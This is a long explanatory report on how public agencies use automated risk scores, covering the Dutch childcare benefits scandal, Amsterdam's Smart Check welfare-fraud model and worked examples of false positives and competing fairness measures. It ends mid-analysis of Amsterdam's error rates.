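# Assessing what public-sector AI systems do to citizens, and the place of human judgement in the decision

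## How public agencies use automated scores, and what there is to assess

Public agencies make millions of decisions about who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes and which family a social worker visits first. Software does a growing part of this work. Some programs only calculate, for example by multiplying a monthly allowance by the number of children. Others give each person or case a risk score, a number or category for how likely some outcome is, such as an error in a claim. The agency then picks a threshold and treats cases that score above it differently. It may investigate an applicant who scores above the threshold, while an applicant just below it may never learn that a score existed.

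Public agencies used computers in their casework long before the present wave of artificial intelligence. In *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat*, van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis trace the practice in the Netherlands back to the 1960s and 1970s, when officials usually knew the claimant in person and computers only printed the letters. Later, computers supplied standard paragraphs of reasoning, and in the 1990s large agencies began to let them make the decisions.

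### From application to outcome

When parents in the Netherlands register a birth with their municipality, the population register passes the child's details to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit. The bank's software prepares an application, and in an ordinary case the parents only have to confirm it. Van Eck and colleagues report that the computer made 77 per cent of the resulting decisions in 2014. Officials made the rest, either because risk rules called for an extra check or because the family had ties abroad and the data were insufficient. The tax service worked in much the same way. Its computers settled 90 per cent of 11 million annual returns, and risk rules sent the rest to staff.

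For such applications, software thus both selects the people the agency will check and determines the outcome for most of the others.

If the same parents had applied for a subsidised home, the agency might have used a score to rank them against other applicants. Child benefit goes to everyone who qualifies, but homes, shelter beds and social workers' hours are limited. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes hierarchical schemes, in which the agency sorts applicants into categories by need or risk and serves the highest category first. With 100 places and 60 people in the top category, all 60 get one. If the next category holds 80 people, each has a one-in-two chance of getting one of the 40 remaining places. Everyone in the lower categories gets nothing, however small the difference in score.

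Scarcity also widens the relative gap between groups, even if the agency treats everyone within a category alike. Suppose that 100 people from each of two districts, North and South, seek help. The top category holds 40 people from North and 10 from South, the middle one 40 from each, and the bottom one 20 from North and 50 from South. With 130 places, filled from the top category down, 80 per cent of North and 50 per cent of South get help. With 50 places, the figures fall to 40 and 10 per cent. The gap is 30 percentage points both times, but applicants from North are 1.6 times as likely as those from South to get help in the first case and four times as likely in the second. A weighted scheme, which reserves a share of the places for each category, avoids the sharp cut-off, but some people in the category with the greatest need may then go without while others in lower categories are served.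 Moon and Guha deliberately leave out the appeals and staff judgement that a real service would have, but a ranking and a shortage are enough to produce the effect.

Agencies often say that such systems only support an official. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish predictions, which estimate an unknown value, from recommendations, which suggest an action, and from decisions. Under the guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision once it is applied automatically. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, can make this distinction less clear in practice, and courts have had to rule on when a score already counts as the decision.

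### Rules, trained models and language models

The simplest software applies fixed rules that people have written. For example, the amount of Dutch child benefit changes when a child turns six or twelve, and no program has to learn that from data.

A model trained on past cases works differently. Its builders give it files with known answers, such as old claims that investigators found correct or incorrect, and it derives a pattern that it applies to new claims. These answers, or labels, limit what the model can learn, because they record what investigators looked for and found, which may differ a good deal from what was actually wrong or right in the claims.

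A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, which lets it write documents such as a summary of a case file or a draft letter. It can affect a case without producing a score, because an official who reads only the summary depends on what the summary includes.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers only some automated scoring systems. It does not cover those that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also exclude basic data processing and simple predictions, such as an average of past values. One paragraph of the guidelines appears to exclude logistic regression too, a long-established statistical method that weights each fact about a case and turns the total into a probability.

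The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) objects to this. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts, argues that simpler systems can perform as well as complex ones and can also discriminate. One supplier of employment software told the agency that the definition pushes people to say they have only regression tools, not AI, although such tools "can be just as problematic". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reads the guidelines more generously. According to ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, logistic regression falls outside the law only where it is used to improve mathematical optimisation, and is covered where it helps decide who is eligible for a benefit. The wording permits that reading, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether it is correct.

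An assessment of what happens to citizens should cover simple calculations as well as machine learning, whether or not the calculations count as AI. A family that loses its income because of a faulty formula is no better off than one that loses it because of a faulty trained model, and a mistake in a fixed rule recurs in every case where the rule applies.

### What a flag is worth

A model that looks accurate can still flag mostly innocent people if the base rate, the share of cases that have the property the system looks for, is low. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a benefit and 2 per cent of them make a wrongful claim. A model correctly flags 80 per cent of these 2,000 people, or 1,600, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 98,000, or 4,900.

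| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claim | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Rightful claim | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 are false positives, people whom the system flags although there was nothing to find. They make up 75 per cent of everyone flagged, so about three flagged people in four did nothing wrong. With a base rate *b*, a hit rate *h* and a rate of wrong flags *f*, the share of flagged people who do have a wrongful claim is

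*b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

or, here, 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), which is just under 25 per cent. If the base rate were 20 per cent, the same model would be right about four flagged people in five.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a higher threshold cut the hit rate to 50 per cent and the wrong flags to 1 per cent, the agency would find 1,000 wrongful claims, miss the other 1,000 and flag 980 innocent people. The agency cannot work out by arithmetic which result is better.

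A risk model used for British housing benefit is a real parallel to the worked example. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) justified using the model nationally with a pilot in which two of every three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over three years of use, however, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people were investigated for nothing, according to official figures reported in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). A lower base rate of wrong payments, a weaker model or a lower threshold could each have caused this fall in the share of correct flags. That share, one in three, was still higher than in the worked example. Big Brother Watch put the cost of the unnecessary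 checks at about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 a person, which covers the department's expense but not the claimants'.

### Four questions for an assessment

An agency that wants to know how its system affects people has to ask whether the system is accurate, which people it gets wrong, what happens to a person it flags, and whether outcomes are better than under the previous procedure. It has to assess each separately, because a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

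An overall accuracy figure can mislead. The model in the example classifies 94.7 per cent of applicants correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would reach 98 per cent without finding any of the cases the agency is looking for. Hits, misses and false positives therefore need separate figures. Misses are the hardest to count, because investigators learn the truth only about the claims they open. An agency can estimate them by also checking a random sample of the claims its system let through.

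The 4,900 false positives might be spread evenly across the population or concentrated in one part of it. If one district has a fifth of the rightful claimants but half of the false positives, 12.5 per cent of its rightful claimants face an investigation, against about 3 per cent elsewhere, even though the overall rate is still 5 per cent. There are several competing measures of whether errors are spread fairly, a difficulty Amsterdam met when it tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model.

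The consequence of a flag can range from a phone call to the loss of an income. In January 2022 the British MP Kate Osamor told Parliament that 29 constituents had contacted her after the DWP suspended their universal credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, for up to 11 months (Stevens, *Risky business*). She said they had received little explanation beyond a suspicion of fraud. Complaints to one MP don't establish how common such suspensions were, but they show how much harm a single false positive can do. Even a successful objection may not undo that harm. Van Eck and colleagues found that Dutch agencies pass automated decisions to one another as data, and that a correction at the first agency does not always reach the others.

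The system can perform better than the procedure it replaced. If the agency in the example had opened 6,500 claims at random, it would have found about 130 wrongful ones instead of 1,600 and checked 6,370 innocent people instead of 4,900. Random checks spread the burden evenly, though, and experienced officials might choose better than chance, or worse for some groups. Judging whether the system is an improvement therefore requires evidence about the old procedure.

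Agencies can easily lose such evidence when they replace one tool with another. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) considers an algorithm that replaces COMPAS, an American tool that forecasts reoffending, in parole decisions. If the new tool takes over entirely, the authorities see what its parolees go on to do, but they never learn what would have happened to prisoners who would have been released only under the old tool. They therefore see the new tool's failures but not the failures it prevented, which could lead to its rejection. Running both tools together at least shows where they disagree.

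*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared decisions that staff made alone with decisions they made with an algorithm's help. The researchers could only estimate how the algorithm would have done without staff, because staff had turned away some children it would have picked for investigation, and nobody could observe what investigating those children would have changed. They filled the gap with assumptions favourable to the algorithm, which more or less guaranteed that it would beat unaided staff. The comparison between staff with and without the algorithm deserves more weight because it rests on observed outcomes.

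### The human measure

A system can do well on all these counts and still produce a result that an official looking at the person's case would find absurd. Such a result lacks what the Dutch call *menselijke maat*, the human measure, which means considering the person's circumstances and whether the consequence is proportionate. This requires discretion, which is some freedom to choose among lawful outcomes. Where software has already produced a result, the official also needs the power to override it.

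The argument for discretion is that general rules treat most applicants fairly but can hurt the few whose circumstances the drafters did not foresee. An official can see, for example, that a claimant reported a change late because she was in hospital. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to novel or marginal circumstances. Van Eck and colleagues recommend a human decision-maker as a back-up and a hardship clause, which lets an agency depart from a rule whose effect would be unreasonable.

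The same three scholars also see gains from automation, because citizens no longer depend on the prejudices and moods of individual officials. An official with the discretion to excuse the woman in hospital could also use it to refuse another applicant because of her accent, and exceptions may go mainly to people who know how to ask for them. In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) objects to a public sector that sees citizens as data points, but considers it unrealistic to treat everyone individually. Doing so would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law, so tailor-made solutions should remain exceptional and proportionate.

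Dutch institutions disagreed about this when the government prepared a 2005 law on income-related allowances. According to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, the advisory division of the Council of State warned against passing the law without a hardship clause. The Council for the Judiciary feared that such a clause would cause disputes and frequent appeals. Both had a point, but strict rules do not eliminate an agency's discretion. Van Eck and colleagues argue that much of it moves to the people who design the systems and choose which data to use and how to deal with gaps in the law. Their choices, including mistaken ones, apply to everyone, and few citizens ever see them.

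Allowing officials to be lenient does not ensure that they will be. Dutch social security law has long let agencies waive a repayment for "urgent reasons". In a parliamentary debate transcribed by 1848, a Dutch political monitoring service, an MP said that appeals to this clause almost never succeeded and called it a dead letter. Courts have since read it more broadly, as the government noted in its reply to MPs on a new enforcement bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). The bill is meant to guide discretion by requiring the agency to weigh, for every sanction, the nature and gravity of the breach, how far the person is to blame, and the agency's own part in the problem. Officials may still reach different conclusions, but they have to address the same factors, and a reviewer can compare their reasons. The government conceded that staff will also need a supportive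 workplace culture. The lower house passed the bill on 2 July 2026, according to a record from the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026).

Agencies may also lack the time for individual attention. In June 2026 the Dutch interior minister told parliament that a separate bill to strengthen citizens' safeguards in administrative law needed substantial revision and would take effect in stages, to take more account of what the agencies can carry out (Heerma, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*).

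## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the years up to 2019 the Dutch tax service wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay all the childcare benefit they had received. The scandal brought down a government, and the administrative-law bill that the interior minister is now revising is part of the effort to remedy it. The tax service used a risk model that discriminated, but most of the financial ruin came from rules and decisions that hit families just as hard when the model had not selected them. Writers on AI nevertheless often present the case as the work of an algorithm.

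Childcare benefit refunds part of the cost of registered day care to parents who work or study. Families on low incomes can get back up to 96 per cent and those on high incomes about a third, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The state pays in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends, so an honest family can easily end up owing money.

Toeslagen, the tax service's benefits department, had to pay within eight weeks, usually before it could check anything, which left it open to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected allowances in their names. Toeslagen had focused increasingly on fraud since 2011, and this affair strengthened that focus.

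### How the model picked applications

The best account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office began using the model in 2013. Staff trained it on past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect, and regularly added new examples. The resulting scorecard gave a value to each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery.

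Each month the model used the scorecard to give every new application and change a risk score between 0 and 1. An application had to score on several indicators to rank near the top. Officials manually checked the 100 highest. The office said that in principle it checked everything above 0.8 and then added the next highest scores. Software turned almost all the other draft decisions into formal ones.

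The official who received a case could not see which indicators had raised its score. If the distance to the nursery had raised it, checking the address might have settled the matter. Without knowing the indicators, the official had to search the whole file for faults, and under the rules of the time even a trivial one could be enough to rule against the parent.

The training examples recorded the office's own judgements, so the model could also learn any habit officials had of scrutinising some groups more closely than others.

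One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The surviving scorecards and training results show it in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax service said it had been in use since 2013. Applicants without Dutch nationality got a higher score, whatever their nationality. A parent with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch.

Nationality partly affects the right to the benefit, because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully. But the indicator tested this poorly, since it raised the score of a German registered with a Dutch municipality and of a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit, both of whom could be fully entitled. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the office could have combined nationality with registration and residence status, which would have predicted entitlement better and depended less on nationality. It concluded that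 the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The government argued to Amnesty International that checking for Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this because the answer to the citizenship question changed the score.

Officials also used nationality outside the model. From July 2013, one of them requested monthly counts of applications by nationality to spot sudden increases. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the office retrieved the data of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. In its summary of the case, the office wrote that it had found no link between nationality and abuse, and that a shared location was a likelier explanation.

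### From a flag to a debt

The director of the benefits office said that the model was meant to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year. But when the model flagged an application, the office could hold back the payment while it asked for documents. If an official then approved the application, the family received the arrears. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect of a flag as a suspension of benefits. For a family that had to pay a nursery every month, a long delay had much the same effect as a suspension.

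Parents who asked which document was missing, or what was wrong with the ones they had sent, often got no answer. If the official then found a fault, the office reclaimed the whole benefit and stopped future payments, a practice that became known as the all-or-nothing approach. The fault could be just a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution.

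Suppose a low-income family has €12,500 in childcare costs. The state refunds 96 per cent, or €12,000, and the family owes the nursery the other €500 but pays only €250. The family has met 98 per cent of the costs, so under a proportionate rule it would keep 98 per cent of the benefit and repay €240. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the state reclaimed the full €12,000, fifty times as much. The poorest families faced the largest debts because they had received the largest benefits. A high-income family with the same costs and the same kind of fault would have had to repay about €4,200.

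Many could not pay in instalments either. An official who reviewed a flagged case could label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. If such a parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the office added a label of deliberate intent or gross negligence, without investigating the parent's intent. This label barred the parent from a payment plan. According to Amnesty, the office used the €3,000 limit purely to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The family in the example would have exceeded both limits and owed €12,000 at once. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs, their health or their marriages.

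Parents could appeal, but for years the courts did not help them. The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the law required the benefits office to reclaim the full amount. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the same law allowed the office to set the benefit in proportion to what the parents had paid, and required it to weigh the consequences of a repayment.

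### How much of the harm came from the model

At 100 applications a month, officials would have checked about 8,400 of the model's selections from 2013 through 2019. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, according to a government figure cited by Amnesty International. Even if every selection had been a different innocent family, the model would have accounted for only a fifth of the 42,000. This estimate is rough because the monthly figure comes from staff statements and may have been higher in some years, and because not everyone who came forward was a victim. Still, the model is unlikely to have selected most of the families.

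Many of the others came from group investigations. A special team looked for childminding agencies and nurseries that organised fraud, and then examined all the parents who used them. The team acted on tips from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax service. According to the tax service, the team sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores for extra information but did not use them to choose cases.

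The all-or-nothing approach, the fraud labels and the case law applied once the office had opened a file, whether or not the model had selected it. Without the model, officials would have opened other files and demanded the same sums. The family in the example would have owed €240 under a proportionate rule, even if the model had still selected its file.

The discrimination was wrong in itself, and the harsh rules made it far worse. Suppose the office checks non-Dutch families more often, and so finds a small fault in the papers of 2 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent of Dutch families. If each family with a fault must repay €240, the average loss across all families is €2.40 in the Dutch group and €4.80 in the non-Dutch group. If each must repay €12,000, the averages are €120 and €240. The non-Dutch group loses twice as much in both cases, but the gap grows from €2.40 to €120.

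Accounts of the scandal often blur these distinctions. *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, by Blokker, treats the benefits model as an application of SyRI, a separate government data-linking system that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020. Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, states that the tax service used data on dual nationality in its automatic risk classification, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens examined the scorecards and found that dual nationality had never been an indicator. The benefits office did keep this data without needing it, and officials looked it up in fraud investigations. Amnesty, more careful than many who cite it, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

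The distinction matters for the remedy. An agency that believed the model had caused the scandal might remove the nationality indicator or switch the model off, but still demand full repayment from families it had picked by other means.

### Who had warned, and how the harm came to light

In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. Their warnings were about the system in general, not false accusations of fraud.

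Childcare providers made more specific complaints. Nextens, a Dutch tax-news service, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax service was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents lost their benefit. Nearly all of those who lost it were of foreign origin.

The data protection authority received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017 and questioned the tax service. In July the tax service answered that it held no dual-nationality data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Almost two years later the director of the benefits office admitted that this answer was incorrect or incomplete.

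In 2017 one of the tax service's own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had treated the parents in one group investigation wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice. In August of that year the Ombudsman published a report on 232 families and called the tax service's approach disproportionately harsh. But the Ombudsman could only make recommendations, and the courts were still ruling in the tax service's favour.

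The affair became a national issue in 2018. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained and published documents, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions that ministers answered late or incompletely. A government advisory committee then concluded that the benefits office had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and overstepped them.

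A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in public in 2020. In its December report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the committee blamed lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the tax service. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. It also admitted that the tax service had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

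A later, fuller parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy across the welfare state reported in 2024. In a June 2026 debate transcribed by 1848, an MP recalled two of its main recommendations, that Parliament should rewrite general administrative law around the citizen, with more personal contact, and that the state should make legal help easier to get, partly by paying legal-aid lawyers better. The inquiry thus went well beyond the model and considered what citizens can do when an agency is wrong.

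The data protection authority imposed two fines, including one of €2.75 million on the finance ministry in December 2021 for its use of nationality in childcare benefit. The authority's chairman said the fine could not undo the consequences, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

The second fine, of €3.7 million in April 2022, concerned a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Some of the childcare parents were on it, but DutchNews' *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021) puts the total at 270,000 names, including those of minors. The tax service used the list from 2013 until 2020, when journalists exposed it, and had kept a forerunner since 2001. According to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), the entries were often wrong, and managers had told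 staff to consider people's nationality and appearance when judging the risk of fraud.

### Which questions the tax service had asked

The tax service had asked only one of the four assessment questions, whether the model was accurate, and only in a technical sense. It retrained the model regularly and tested whether each indicator still helped to predict an incorrect application, although it had no documentation of any training before March 2016. Even a good result would have shown only that the model could predict the office's own judgements, not how many of the flagged parents had intended to cheat.

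Amnesty found that the tax service had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. The service removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer had predictive value. According to the service, better public information and a clearer application form had reduced the number of mistakes. By the same test, the indicator would have stayed if it had still predicted mistakes. After a tip from an outsider, the data protection authority asked whether the tax service was treating people unequally.

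Outsiders also asked most of the questions about consequences. The office knew that large repayments were a danger, since its stated aim was to spare parents from them. Counting how many flagged families later faced full repayment, and for what kind of fault, would have tested whether the model served that aim. The Ombudsman's 232 cases provided part of the answer four years after the model's introduction.

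The office measured success by whether its new methods against fraud recovered enough money to cover their own cost. By that standard, a wrongful demand for €12,000 counted as a better result than a correct one for €240. To find out whether the model improved on the earlier procedure, the office would have needed to compare the model's selections with those of officials or with a random sample, and count wrongful accusations as harm.

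### Compensation in 2026

After the 2020 report, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward. Amnesty objected that a fixed sum took no account of individual cases and offered no redress for discrimination. Parents with greater losses can claim more, but those claims have taken years.

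By mid-2026 the government had finished nearly all the individual assessments of whether a parent is a victim, according to a letter to parliament in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). Claims for additional damage now go through a government scheme, MijnHerstel, or a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. Sandra Palmen, the former legal adviser who is now the minister responsible, wants every parent entitled to additional compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027.

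That target is in danger. The foundation completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet it, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Parents wait 180 days before the foundation takes up their claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Palmen has set up a task force to speed up the work.

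The scheme has also made mistakes in the parents' favour. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000 or more. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal memos, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If the number is right, these payments cost at least €600 million. The ministry will not reclaim the money.

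After the scandal, a generous test was easy to defend, because a strict one would have put the burden of proof back on people the state had already disbelieved. But the generous test led to wrong payments, which officials had warned about internally, and the extra cases made parents with serious losses wait longer.

Money does not cover all the harm, since some of the affected families had children taken into care. The government had promised to review all these children's files, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review would not go ahead for the time being.

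The children may have more success in court. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court of The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three MPs have asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). If it stands, other children could bring similar claims. A separate government bill would set clearer steps and deadlines for the help that municipalities give parents, and would apply the same terms to parents living abroad (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

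### Changes to the law

In 2020, parliament added a hardship clause to the law on allowances, fifteen years after the Council of State's advisory division had asked for one. The clause lets the benefits office depart from the rules where they would lead to serious unfairness. Together with the 2019 rulings, it means officials can no longer argue that the law requires them to demand everything back. However, it covers only the allowances, and the "urgent reasons" clause in social security law, which has hardly been used in practice, shows that such clauses depend on officials and courts being willing to use them.

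The bill to strengthen safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act would apply to government decisions in general. PONT Data&Privacy's *Bill strengthening safeguard function Awb* (2025) describes the version the government put out for consultation. An agency would have to depart from a binding statutory rule if the result were out of proportion to the legislator's aim. It would also have to hear a person before making an unexpected decision that would seriously reduce their spending power. The agency would have to include understandable reasons in its decisions, along with the contact details of an official who knows the file, and it could correct obvious mistakes more easily.

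These rules would have helped the parents in the scandal a good deal. The family with the €250 shortfall could have explained itself before the demand arrived, and the office would have had to justify taking €12,000. The bill would do less about how an agency selects people for checks. In a fully automated process, the agency has to consider special circumstances only if it knows of them, so the citizen must usually raise them in an objection. The explanatory notes also leave open whether understandable reasons include an explanation of how an algorithm contributed.

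Dutch law has no general statute on automated decisions to fill this gap. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, explain that agencies may generally decide for themselves whether to use an algorithm, within the limits of privacy law and the principles of good administration. A citizen can contest an individual decision in the administrative courts but has to go to the civil courts to challenge the use of the system itself. A parent could therefore appeal against a repayment without the judge examining why the office had picked that family.

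The bill is still some way from becoming law. The MP who recalled the inquiry's recommendations in June 2026 complained that it had been missing for years, though it is now in the coalition agreement. Heerma, who is revising it partly in response to the consultation, gave no date for the new text. The narrower bill on sanctions and repayments in social security is already before the senate, according to BILL's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*.

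## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019, while the childcare benefits scandal was unfolding, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a risk model meant to treat people fairly. It would select applications for closer investigation from people seeking welfare, the basic income support that Dutch municipalities pay. The city did much of what the tax service had neglected. It assessed the risks to human rights, tested the model for bias before using it and measured the bias of its own caseworkers for comparison. In a live pilot in 2023, the model still made more mistakes with some groups than with others, and the city dropped it.

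The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on personal data that it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries, published the analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Officials and critics give their accounts in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article Lighthouse produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

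### The model and its safeguards

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or, in some cases, visit the home unannounced. The investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. In those cases, Bodaar said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

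Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators and to be right more often. In an internal document, staff projected that it would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a trained model that calculates an applicant's score by adding up a separate contribution from each fact about them. Staff, unlike officials at the tax service, can therefore see which facts raised a score. Smart Check used 15 facts, or features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies, facts such as a postcode that can stand in for ethnic origin. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to the investigators.

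The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare claimants, so problems were far more common in the training data than among the people the model would later score. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city says it consulted, warned that the model could learn the caseworkers' past biases, the same danger as at the tax service.

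According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public algorithm register entry for Smart Check, the city assessed the effects on data protection and human rights and divided the handling of flagged applications among three officials. An enforcement officer checked whether the flagged application warranted an investigation, a colleague carried out the investigation, and someone from the income department decided on the benefit. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to counter automation bias.

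This arrangement protected applicants better against a wrongful refusal than against a wrongful investigation. Only the officer who checked the flag could spare someone the investigation. By the time the income department decided, investigators might already have gone through the applicant's bank statements or visited their home.

### Four measures of the same errors

Lighthouse obtained the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. In the table, "blameless" applicants are those whose applications did not warrant an investigation.

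| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants (statistical parity compares this) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the blameless (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

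The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The measures disagree because the two groups have different base rates, which follow from the figures in the table. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88 per cent of the blameless ones. The blameless were therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40 per cent, of the group, and the other 60 per cent had applications that warranted an investigation. For Dutch applicants the same division gives 53 per cent blameless and a base rate of 47 per cent. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the results would be:

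| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation, flagged | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Warranted investigation, missed | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Blameless, flagged | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Blameless, not flagged | 2,261 | 3,928 |

The model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, but it also correctly flagged many more of them, so mistakes made up a smaller share of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rate doesn't include correct flags. It is the share of blameless applicants who were wrongly flagged, which was 1,768 of 4,029 for non-Dutch applicants and 1,370 of 5,298 for Dutch applicants.

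These base rates are several times the 7 per cent that caseworkers flagged, so they probably describe cases that had already attracted suspicion, not Amsterdam's applicants in general. The base rates also depend on officials' judgements. If officials more readily found fault with non-Dutch applicants, the true base rate in that group was below 60 per cent and some of the "correct" flags were mistakes, which none of the four measures can detect.

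Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure was too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but it favours groups with many blameless members. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch 13.70 per cent, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have faced a 34 per cent chance of a wrong flag, compared with 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch applicant.

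Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Let *b* again be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false positive rate, and let *d* be the false discovery rate. Wrong flags then make up *f* × (1 − *b*) of all applicants and correct flags *h* × *b*. Since the ratio of wrong to correct flags is *d* / (1 − *d*),

*f* = *h* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / (1 − *d*)

For non-Dutch applicants this gives 0.592 × 1.482 × 0.5, or 43.9 per cent. The formula also shows that if two groups have different base rates but the same hit rate and false discovery rate, their false positive rates must differ, provided the model makes both correct and wrong flags in each group.

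Any two of the false positive, false negative and false discovery rates can be equal across groups, at least arithmetically. With Amsterdam's base rates, both groups could have a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a false discovery rate of 33 per cent if the model found about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch cases that warranted investigation and 68 per cent of the Dutch ones.

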